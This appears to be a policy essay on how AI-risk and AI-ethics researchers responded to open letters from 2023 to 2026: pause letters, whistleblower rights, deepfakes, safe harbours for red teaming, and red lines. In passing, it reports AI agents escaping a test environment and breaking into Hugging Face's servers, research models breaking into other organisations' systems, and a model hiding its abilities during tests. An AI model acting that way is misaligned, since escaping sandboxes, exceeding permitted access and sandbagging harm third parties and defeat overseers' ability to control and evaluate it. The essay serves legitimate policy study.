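3. *A futile remedy uses up political will that better ones need.* Nobody has measured this, and the objection has the same gaps in its evidence as the distraction argument.
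4. *So people should support other policies instead.* They could support both, unless they think that the pause would do damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected frightened companies to further restrict access to their models, which would keep out the academics who find security flaws. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical application. They also suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, as compensation for artists whose work the companies had used without payment. Mitchell's objection to the pause was that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

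Lazar and colleagues cared more about who would decide. They wanted to ask whether there was "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all", and criticised consulting the public only on the rules for a "god-like AI" that companies had already chosen to build. Asking whether such a majority existed could lead to a more drastic policy than a pause.

Bender later objected to an international AI treaty, arguing that nuclear treaties bind governments' own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain private companies. Governments have restrained private companies by treaty before. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals made by private companies.

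### The evidence for the forecasts

The last objection is that nobody has good grounds for predicting extinction. Lazar and colleagues made a version of this objection with their point about an unforeseeable scientific advance. Richards and co-authors argued that uncertainty grows so quickly over time that planning around long-range forecasts is impractical. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) is similarly sceptical of two newer works, the scenario "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He divides their case into three steps, an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment (an AI pursuing goals that kill people), and questions each one.

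| Premise | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody has any record of AI causing extinction from which to calculate the odds. | True, but no record could exist of something that can happen only once. |
| 2. The probabilities that experts give are personal opinions. | True. The low estimates are opinions too. |
| 3. The danger depends on an unpredictable scientific advance. | Progress since 2023 has made this much less reassuring. |
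| 4. Governments should not give priority to a danger without better evidence. | The worse the outcome, the less likely it has to be before governments can safely ignore it. |

The first two premises hold. Loi and colleagues contrast an expert's forecast with the odds for a coin, which anyone can check by tossing it repeatedly. A survey of machine-learning researchers produced a much-quoted median estimate of 5% for an outcome such as extinction, but that figure is only a measure of what the researchers believed, and stating it more precisely would not make it more reliable.

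The third reason was much stronger in 2023. Systems have since gained many abilities that sceptics thought distant, and leading companies now use them to do a growing share of AI research. These advances make "a way off yet", as Lazar and colleagues described most signers' view, an unsafe assumption for planning, though they don't show that AI will escape human control or that it would kill everyone if it did. Forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so it makes sense to prepare for fast progress as well as slow.

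*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, defends the principle that answers the fourth premise. Under this principle, a bad enough outcome can justify action even when it is unlikely. Airlines follow it when they take seriously a fault that would bring down one flight in a million. Its weakness is that it seems to require action on any danger someone can imagine, provided the outcome is bad enough, which is what Loi and colleagues dislike about longtermist calculations. Applying the principle to AI therefore requires evidence that the danger is not just imagined, such as tests of what models can do and how they behave when people try to restrain them.

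Loi and colleagues also describe another route to catastrophe, in which governments use AI to violate rights, democracy erodes, and countries can no longer cooperate to deal with the next existential threat. They consider this as plausible as AI escaping control, and complain that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. Anyone who accepts a low bar for extinction scenarios should accept it here too, which would give research on present harms a place in preventing catastrophe.

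Richards and co-authors added a more hopeful argument. A superintelligent system would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and humanity would have many chances to refuse to go further. Expecting humanity to stop in time, however, means expecting somebody to call for a stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could still refuse once such a system existed, because it might deceive or bypass them. They put more trust in decisions made beforehand, and observe that FLI's pause letter was an attempt at one.

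### The appeals of 2025

AI ethics scholars did not answer the two big appeals of 2025 with prominent counter-statements like those of 2023. The closest was a paper from AlgorithmWatch, published in the same month as the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The paper rejected the attention given to superintelligence, but it was about longtermism in general and did not discuss the call.

The organisers had reworded their appeals in ways that answer some of the objections. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists engineered pandemics alongside disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The superintelligence statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence and losses of "freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" before extinction, as Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* reported.

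| Objection | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Largely answered: it names several present harms | Partly: it names social harms, but as results of a future technology |
| Exaggeration | Not answered: AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" | Not answered: it takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously |
| Organisers and allies | Partly: FLI did not organise it, but catastrophic-risk groups did | Partly: FLI organised it, but no head of a leading US AI company signed |
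| Blaming machines | Partly: some of its dangers come from people's use of AI | Largely answered: the organisers blame companies for racing |
| Remedy | Partly: it leaves governments to choose the prohibitions | Partly: it requires public support, but does little about systems already in use |
| Evidence | Not answered: it gives no basis for "soon" | Partly: it makes scientific consensus a condition for going ahead |

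Lazar and colleagues' question about a democratic majority has the clearest answer, since the Future of Life Institute now wants strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. Its director, Anthony Aguirre, said in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK". Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* mocked the Global Call's remedy of leaving the red lines to governments, although the call's examples included a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, which researchers who study AI's present harms have long wanted.

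The charge of exaggeration is the hardest objection to remove by redrafting, because the organisers believe the claims that their critics call exaggerated. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who often disputes companies' claims about their models, signed the Global Call despite a reservation of this kind. In *AI red lines*, he explained that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" but had signed because people had done too little about the risks.

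Bender and Hanna have not changed their position. On the podcast about Sanders' panel, Hanna acknowledged that the senator had mentioned data centres and labour, but was frustrated that he treated them as asides. Maréchal thought that progressives were committing the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy" by allying with people who fear extinction simply because both groups were fighting the technology industry.

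## A right to warn: the June 2024 letter from AI company employees

On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted employees of AI companies to be able to speak about risks without losing their jobs or their money. They did not ask any company to pause or to change its models. People who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction can still agree that AI companies should not silence their staff.

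### The signers and the exit agreements

By TIME's count, eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signers, all from OpenAI, were anonymous, and four of them still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer still at either company. Readers cannot check the anonymous signatures, but it is telling that no current OpenAI employee signed openly.

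Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement a year earlier, endorsed the letter. No prominent present-harm researcher joined them, which is a pity, because present-harm researchers had the best-known grievance of this kind. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots". She said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of taking confidential documents. The 2024 signers acknowledged that they were "not the first" to speak about such problems, but named no predecessors.

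Their immediate complaint concerned OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, also left the company that May. VentureBeat reported that their departures had added to concern about OpenAI's safety practices.

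Before the letter came out, and within a week of Piper's report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual. Press coverage deserves more credit for these changes than the letter does. According to CapEdge, Altman confirmed in August that OpenAI had removed both the ban on criticism and the terms that let it cancel equity.

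### One sentence for several fears

The signers list all the dangers in a single sentence, which runs from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" through manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction".

The order of the risks accommodates present-harm researchers. Inequality comes first, and the words "further" and "existing" imply that the harm is already under way. Extinction comes last, as one possible result of losing control. The signers gave no probabilities and did not rank the dangers, but they called all of them "serious risks". A reader who thinks extinction is a fantasy would have to accept that label for it, and might also dislike seeing inequality at what looks like the mild end of a scale.

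But the letter's demand doesn't depend on that sentence. The signers never defined "risk-related", so their principles cover employees with very different concerns. One employee might discover that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, and another that a new model hides its abilities during tests. Each may think the other is worrying about the wrong thing, but both need permission to tell somebody outside the company and protection from punishment for doing so.

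Procedural demands, which concern who may speak or how people make decisions, have this advantage over demands for a particular decision. A pause, for example, would have helped the second employee more than the first. The disadvantage is that the dispute over priorities returns as soon as somebody has to decide which warnings to act on.

### Warning about something legal

Whistleblower laws usually protect an employee who reports that an employer has broken the law. The signers used "a right to warn" to mean the freedom to report a serious risk even if no one has broken a law. They argued that they needed this freedom because many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

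A real case followed in July 2024, when The Washington Post reported OpenAI employees' warnings that the company had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues then asked Altman about the warnings and about agreements that might have silenced staff, according to Whistleblower Network News.

A tester in a similar position might plan a month of work to find out whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but get only a week because her managers have already fixed the launch date. In 2024 no US law required the test, so cutting it short was legal. If she complained to a regulator and the company fired her, she would struggle to win under an ordinary whistleblower law, because she could not name a law that the company had broken. If the managers had also lied to investors about the tests, the law would have protected her for reporting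 the lie to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, but not for warning about the virus.

The gap in whistleblower protection is smaller for some present harms. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, so an employee who reports a biased screening tool can often use existing law. Existing law is less help to employees who report misinformation or the development of a system that might escape control, because both were mostly legal when the letter was published.

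### The four principles

The first principle would stop a company from using contracts to ban criticism about risks, or from punishing critics by interfering with their vested equity. Under this principle, our tester could leave, describe the shortened tests in public and keep her shares.

Under the second, the company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for staff to reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. "Verifiably" means that staff can confirm the company could not identify them, which they can't do with a hotline the company runs itself.

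The third principle would have companies support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same three recipients or with the public, provided they protect trade secrets. The tester could say that she had only a week, but could not publish the model's design. This principle is the vaguest of the four, since a company can claim to support open criticism while promoting only people who keep quiet.

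The fourth and boldest principle would protect people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one exists, but until then staff could go straight to the public. This would give a company that wanted to hear warnings in private a reason to build the channel quickly.

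It also creates the hardest problem, which is deciding whether the process has failed. Suppose the board listens to the tester, takes advice, disagrees with her and launches the model. She may think the process failed, while the board thinks it worked and she lost the argument. The signers named nobody to settle this. A company could also reasonably fear that a sincere but mistaken employee will reveal something useful to attackers or competitors. The signers' only answer was that staff should not release confidential information "unnecessarily".

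### From principles to law

Members of Congress took up the exit agreements that summer. Some OpenAI employees had complained to the SEC that the agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had campaigned against such agreements for more than a decade, wrote to Altman about the complaint on 1 August. Warren and Trahan, both Democrats, sent a separate letter about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers.

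In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with sponsors from both parties. In California, two of the letter's signers, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had supported SB 1047, the state bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. They told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that OpenAI's complaints about it did "not seem in good faith", as Fortune (2024) reported. Wiener reused SB 1047's whistleblower protections in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

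| | The 2024 letter | SB 53 (California law) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may warn | Current and former employees | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
| About what | Any "risk-related" concern | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own rules | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; security flaws; breaches of federal law |
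| To whom | The board, regulators, an independent organisation or the public | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act | Regulators, Congress or people inside the company |

Both texts protect some warnings about legal conduct, which was the letter's main point. SB 53 also makes less dangerous conduct legal by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that skips a test promised in its framework may now be breaking the law, so our tester could take her complaint about the virus test to the attorney general.

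The employee with the Swahili chatbot gained much less. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Bad medical advice that harms patients one at a time does not qualify. The signers had listed inequality and misinformation in the same sentence as extinction, but California's legislators kept only the catastrophic risks. Neither text protects an employee who goes to the press or to an independent research group, so the fourth principle is still only a request.

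### The employee letters of 2026

Far more employees signed letters in 2026, and their demands went beyond the right to speak. Early in the year the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the work. Employees of both companies then published a letter under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided", urging resistance to military pressure to loosen such limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

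In July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

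| Letter | Signers | Who was asked to act | Employers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13, six of them anonymous | AI companies | Their contracts were the complaint |
| We Will Not Be Divided, early 2026 | Hundreds at Google and OpenAI | The signers' own companies | Reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous | The US government | Senior executives signed |

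The surveillance letter is closer to present-harm research, since people can oppose mass surveillance without believing in superintelligence. "Pacing the Frontier" concerns AI that helps build more AI, a typical worry of catastrophic-risk researchers. Neither letter covers the range of dangers that the thirteen signers listed in one sentence in 2024.

The share of signers who were anonymous fell from almost half in 2024 to just under a quarter in July 2026, going by the copy of the list saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). This does not show that staff had become less afraid of their employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the 2026 petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Employees take little risk when they publicly agree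 with their chief scientist. It is more surprising that 267 people still withheld their names.

The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Mowshowitz quotes rough estimates by Andrew Trask, who compared the names on the list with staff numbers on LinkedIn. Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. By these figures, support was broadest at Anthropic, but they don't show what the other 96% of employees across the three companies thought.

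### The dismissals of October 2026

Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing", lost her job at OpenAI about two months after the petition came out. So did two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Their case is a good test of the 2024 principles, although the public still lacks the facts to decide it.

It followed a serious accident that OpenAI revealed in July. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

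When the dismissals became public on 1 October, OpenAI said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it said that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the incidents.

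Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

The researchers gave their own account in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described a different situation:

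- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while he was working on it.
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She had been given it for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
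- Balesni had been working with people at other companies to keep models monitorable, meaning that humans can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour. He said that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

They also denied leaking a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model to The Information, a technology news site, and wrote that the leak had damaged their own work. The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as having fought to let outsiders examine the company's systems.

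The first of the 2024 principles seems to have held. The three publicly criticised OpenAI within days of leaving, and their letter mentions no threat to their equity. Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had expected to lose a lot of money for being free to do the same.

The anonymous channel in the second principle would not have helped much, because Korbak could hardly be METR's contact anonymously. The three asked instead for clear written rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, which the 2024 signers had not requested.

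The dispute depends on how the third principle applies. METR, which OpenAI had chosen, is the kind of independent organisation with relevant expertise that the 2024 signers had in mind. OpenAI broke the principle if it fired the researchers for discussing only risks with METR and Greenblatt, but the principle did not protect them if they revealed trade secrets. The disappearing messages don't settle this, because people use them both to hide misconduct and as an ordinary precaution, and the messages that could show which it was may no longer exist.

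The fourth principle doesn't apply on either account, because it protects people who go public after other routes have failed, and the researchers say they didn't do that. It better fits the case of two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. Constantin found this in a letter from members of Congress that cited The New York Times. Under the 2024 principles, the two employees could have taken their warning to the public if the company had no adequate anonymous channel.

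SB 53 would not fully resolve the case either. It may protect warnings that the three gave to their superiors, but it does not list METR or Redwood Research as recipients. An employer can also give a reason for dismissal unrelated to risk, as Google did with Mitchell in 2021, and voluntary principles provide no judge to decide whether that reason is genuine.

In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire anyone for sharing safety information. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to explain what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

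## A single practice: the 2024 letters on deepfakes and independent testing

Two open letters in early 2024 asked for much less than a pause, and neither required signatories to take a position on extinction. In February, the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch and his colleagues called for laws against harmful deepfakes. In March, a group of academics asked AI companies to stop threatening outsiders who test their products. This would give outsiders some of the protection that employees of AI companies sought for staff in their own letter that June.

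### Deepfakes

Critch was the lead author of *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, published on 21 February 2024. It defines a deepfake as an AI-generated voice, image or video that a reasonable person would mistake for real, and that is either non-consensual or "grossly misleading". Slight alterations don't count, and neither does satire that is easy to recognise as synthetic. A fake photograph of an explosion at a power station does count, although it shows nobody who could refuse consent. It is less clear whether the definition covers a pornographic fake with a caption admitting that AI made it, because the caption would stop a reasonable person from mistaking the image for real but would do little to reduce the harm to the woman shown.

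The signers made three demands. They wanted governments to outlaw deepfake child pornography completely, even when the child is fictional, and to set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates or helps spread a harmful deepfake. They also wanted laws requiring software companies to prevent their audio and visual products from making harmful deepfakes, and holding the companies liable if their safeguards were too easy to get around.

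If a boy uses an app to make a nude picture of a classmate, the second demand would make that a crime. Under the third, the app's maker may also be liable if the boy got past its filter by misspelling a word. Critch and his colleagues wanted both because the people who make deepfakes are often under age, and the threat of punishment does little to stop them. They did not define "too easily" in the third demand. That omission matters most for models that anyone can download, because a skilled user can remove the safeguards, and a strict court ruling could make such models too risky to publish.

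The idea of regulating the whole deepfake supply chain came from people worried about catastrophe. Three weeks before the letter, ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk from AI, used the same title for a policy page, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024). A week before the letter, Miotti and Wasil (2024) proposed in *Combatting deepfakes* that even providers of computing power be held accountable. OpenLetter.net, which hosted the letter, is funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who also signed it.

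The groups that helped with the letter were more mixed. PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024) credits the Center for AI Safety, FLI and the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab with helping to prepare or promote it. The lab is run by Seth Lazar, a critic of the Center's extinction statement.

The signers came from both groups too. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Stuart Russell both signed. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* also lists Yoshua Bengio, and CCStartup lists FLI's president, Max Tegmark. Other signers included the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, the film-maker Chris Weitz and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

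Buolamwini's signature is the most informative because she had worried that talk of extinction would divert money and lawmakers' attention, yet she joined a campaign that two of the main organisations behind such talk were assisting. She gave her own reasons, citing "biometric rights" and the larger burden that abuse of AI places on people who are already marginalised. She, at least, was willing to sign a text about a harm she cared about regardless of who organised it.

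Critch and his colleagues had made the deepfake letter easier to sign by separating its demands from the arguments for them. They listed possible reasons below the statement, including pornography, fraud, elections and the livelihoods of performers, and warned that "not all signers will have the same reasons". Someone who thought the worry about elections was overblown could sign without endorsing that argument, unlike the people who had signed the pause letter while rejecting much of its text.

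The letter launched with more than 300 signatures and had over 850 two days later, when Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) noted that no US federal law targeted deepfakes. The total later reached 1,655, but this may include some unchecked names because OpenLetter.net displays names immediately and has signers check one another afterwards.

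Congress has since enacted part of what the signers wanted. In December 2024 the youth group Encode, whose founder Sneha Revanur had signed the letter, and Americans for Responsible Innovation started a petition supporting two bills on sexual deepfakes. One was the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request (Encode (2024)). President Trump signed it into law in May 2025.

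On sexual images, the Act covers much of the second demand, but it does not address faked voices used for fraud or the liability of software developers, which was the most distinctive part of the supply-chain idea. The letter probably deserves little credit for the Act. *Calls for regulating AI deepfakes are growing*, a short news item on the letter, observed that open letters rarely influence regulation. Fake pornography of Taylor Swift and of schoolgirls in New Jersey also gave lawmakers a more vivid reason to act.

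### Testing without permission

To find out whether a chatbot will write racist abuse, a tester has to ask it for some. AI companies' usage policies generally forbid such requests, and breaking them also breaches the terms of service, so the company can close the tester's account or take legal action.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out the problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the paper that accompanied the March letter. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers cannot check how often this happened.

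They could name Reid Southen, a film artist who tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted film characters. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. It also changed its terms to say that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

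In the United States, a company could sue a researcher under either of two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers using a company's computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised, and a company might argue that its terms set that limit. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting round technical protections on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues' examples of legal threats came mostly from traditional security research. The closest AI case was OpenAI's allegation that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright suit. Account suspension was therefore the likelier danger, though a doctoral student might reasonably fear a lawsuit too.

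Fear also affected what researchers studied. Some told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder tests, such as prompts that produce text instead of more provocative images. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is skewed because it leaves out people whom the rules deterred from doing the research at all.

Some companies already had a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith, but it usually covered only testing for conventional security flaws, such as ways to break into accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so a tester whose findings embarrassed either company would have had to trust it to judge her fairly.

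The signers asked for two protections:

- *A legal safe harbour.* The company promises not to sue. It treats the research as authorised, waives the terms that would forbid it, and makes no claim under Section 1201. If somebody else sues, the company makes it known that the tester acted in good faith.
- *A technical safe harbour.* The company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts. It offers independent review of applications for access, explains suspensions, hears appeals and restores accounts that it closed wrongly.

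In return, testers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or taking their data. A criminal could not escape by claiming to be a researcher, because he would have to show afterwards that he had followed these rules.

However, no company can promise immunity from criminal law, and this puts the two letters in tension. Critch's signers wanted a complete ban on deepfake child pornography and wanted developers to prevent their products from making it. An outsider who tests whether an image generator's safeguards work may commit the crime that the ban creates. Longpre and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbour for such tests.

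### Who signed the March letter

The signers included researchers who study AI's present harms. Nitasha Tiku's report for The Washington Post, *Top AI researchers ask OpenAI, Meta and more to allow independent research*, named Deborah Raji, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the journalist Julia Angwin among the signers. Schaake signed both this letter and the one on deepfakes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had called the pause letter misleading, co-wrote the paper.

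Support from catastrophic-risk researchers is less well documented. The paper thanks Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for advice, but this does not show that they signed. Both had just co-written a paper on AI audits with Tegmark and David Krueger. Longpre (2024) presented the proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* at an October 2024 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and put the number of signers at about 350. The deepfake letter is better evidence that famous people from both groups will sign the same narrow text.

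### What happened to the safe harbour

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained ambiguous. This is a rare case of a company changing its rules in response to one of these campaigns, but OpenAI made the change because of the draft, before anyone had seen the list of signatories.

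Campaigners had asked the US Copyright Office to exempt research on AI's trustworthiness from Section 1201, and the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) cited the 350 signatures as evidence that legal fears were deterring researchers. The Office refused the exemption in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, found that the harm came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than Section 1201.

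The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this reasoning, because testers who are not breaking a law don't need an exemption from it. But the reasoning left testers still dependent on the companies' terms.

Two later texts contain promises close to those the signers requested. One is the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). Bengio and Schaake chaired working groups that drafted it. The other is a voluntary framework that HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, offers its customers.

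| | March 2024 proposal | EU code, July 2025 | HackerOne framework, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Anyone who follows the disclosure rules | Evaluators who meet criteria that the company publishes | Good-faith testers of an adopting company's AI |
| What they may study | Any flaw, including outputs that the usage policy forbids | Systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models | AI systems that the company owns or controls |
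| Lawsuits | The company promises not to sue | No "legal" retaliation | The company promises not to sue |
| Accounts and terms | Reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts; appeals | No "technical" retaliation | Limited exemptions from the terms of service |

In some respects the EU code gives testers more than the signers had sought. Companies that sign it must normally give chosen evaluators free access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and usually cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But each company still writes the criteria for choosing its evaluators. Meta, which received the March letter, declined to sign the code.

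Practice had changed less by early 2026. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still tightly controlled outside testing. OpenAI selected the members of its own testing network and might use some of them for only five to ten hours a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of the auditing institute AVERI, still called for safe harbours and noted that companies could approximate them by contract without waiting for legislation.

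Lawmakers have shown more interest in audits that companies commission. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for independent compliance audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor may see confidential material that outside testers cannot, but the company chooses the auditor and the audit checks compliance, so Southen's question about film characters might never come up.

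The 2024 safe harbour covered only released products, so it would not have helped with the accidents that most alarmed people in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in Science, that outsiders could not have discovered or verified this themselves.

### Agreement without shared reasons

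The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of settlement an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. The safe harbour shows how well this can work, because its advocates could make the same demand to different audiences. They told the press that testing would protect consumers from bias, copyright infringement and non-consensual intimate images, as Mearian reported. For policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* stressed that company rules stopped researchers from probing chatbots for threats to national security.

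Agreement on deepfakes does not show that the signers shared larger priorities. A foundation dividing $10 million between research on biased hiring software and research on loss of control would learn nothing about how to split the money from the fact that Buolamwini and Russell both oppose deepfakes. Presenting the deepfake letter as a reconciliation of the two fields would be a misreading. The broad statements were not much better guides to their signers' priorities, as Bruce Schneier's signature on the extinction statement showed, but the deepfake letter at least specified what its signers wanted governments to do.

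As with the right to warn, the dispute over priorities can return when somebody puts the demand into practice, if researchers must compete for something limited. A company can promise not to sue any tester, whether they study bias or viruses. But places in an access programme are limited, so whoever reviews the applications must decide whose research matters more.

The EU code ties access and protection to systemic risks. A researcher who wants to know whether a model helps with biological weapons clearly qualifies, but one who suspects that a customer-service chatbot is ruder to people with African names may not. That researcher would then still depend on the company's goodwill.

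## What a red line is and where the term came from

People in AI policy had been using the term "red line" in two ways for about seven years when campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. Digital-rights groups applied it to practices they wanted European law to ban, such as scanning every face in a public square. Scientists who feared catastrophe applied it to things no AI system should be able to do, such as copying itself without permission.

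In both cases a red line is a prohibition on something that its supporters consider unacceptable in any circumstances. To turn one into a working rule, somebody has to settle four things:

- the prohibited thing, which may be an action, a product or an ability;
- the trigger, meaning the event that breaks the rule, such as training a system, selling it or switching it on;
- the test, meaning how anyone finds out whether that event has happened;
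- the enforcer, who can stop or punish it.

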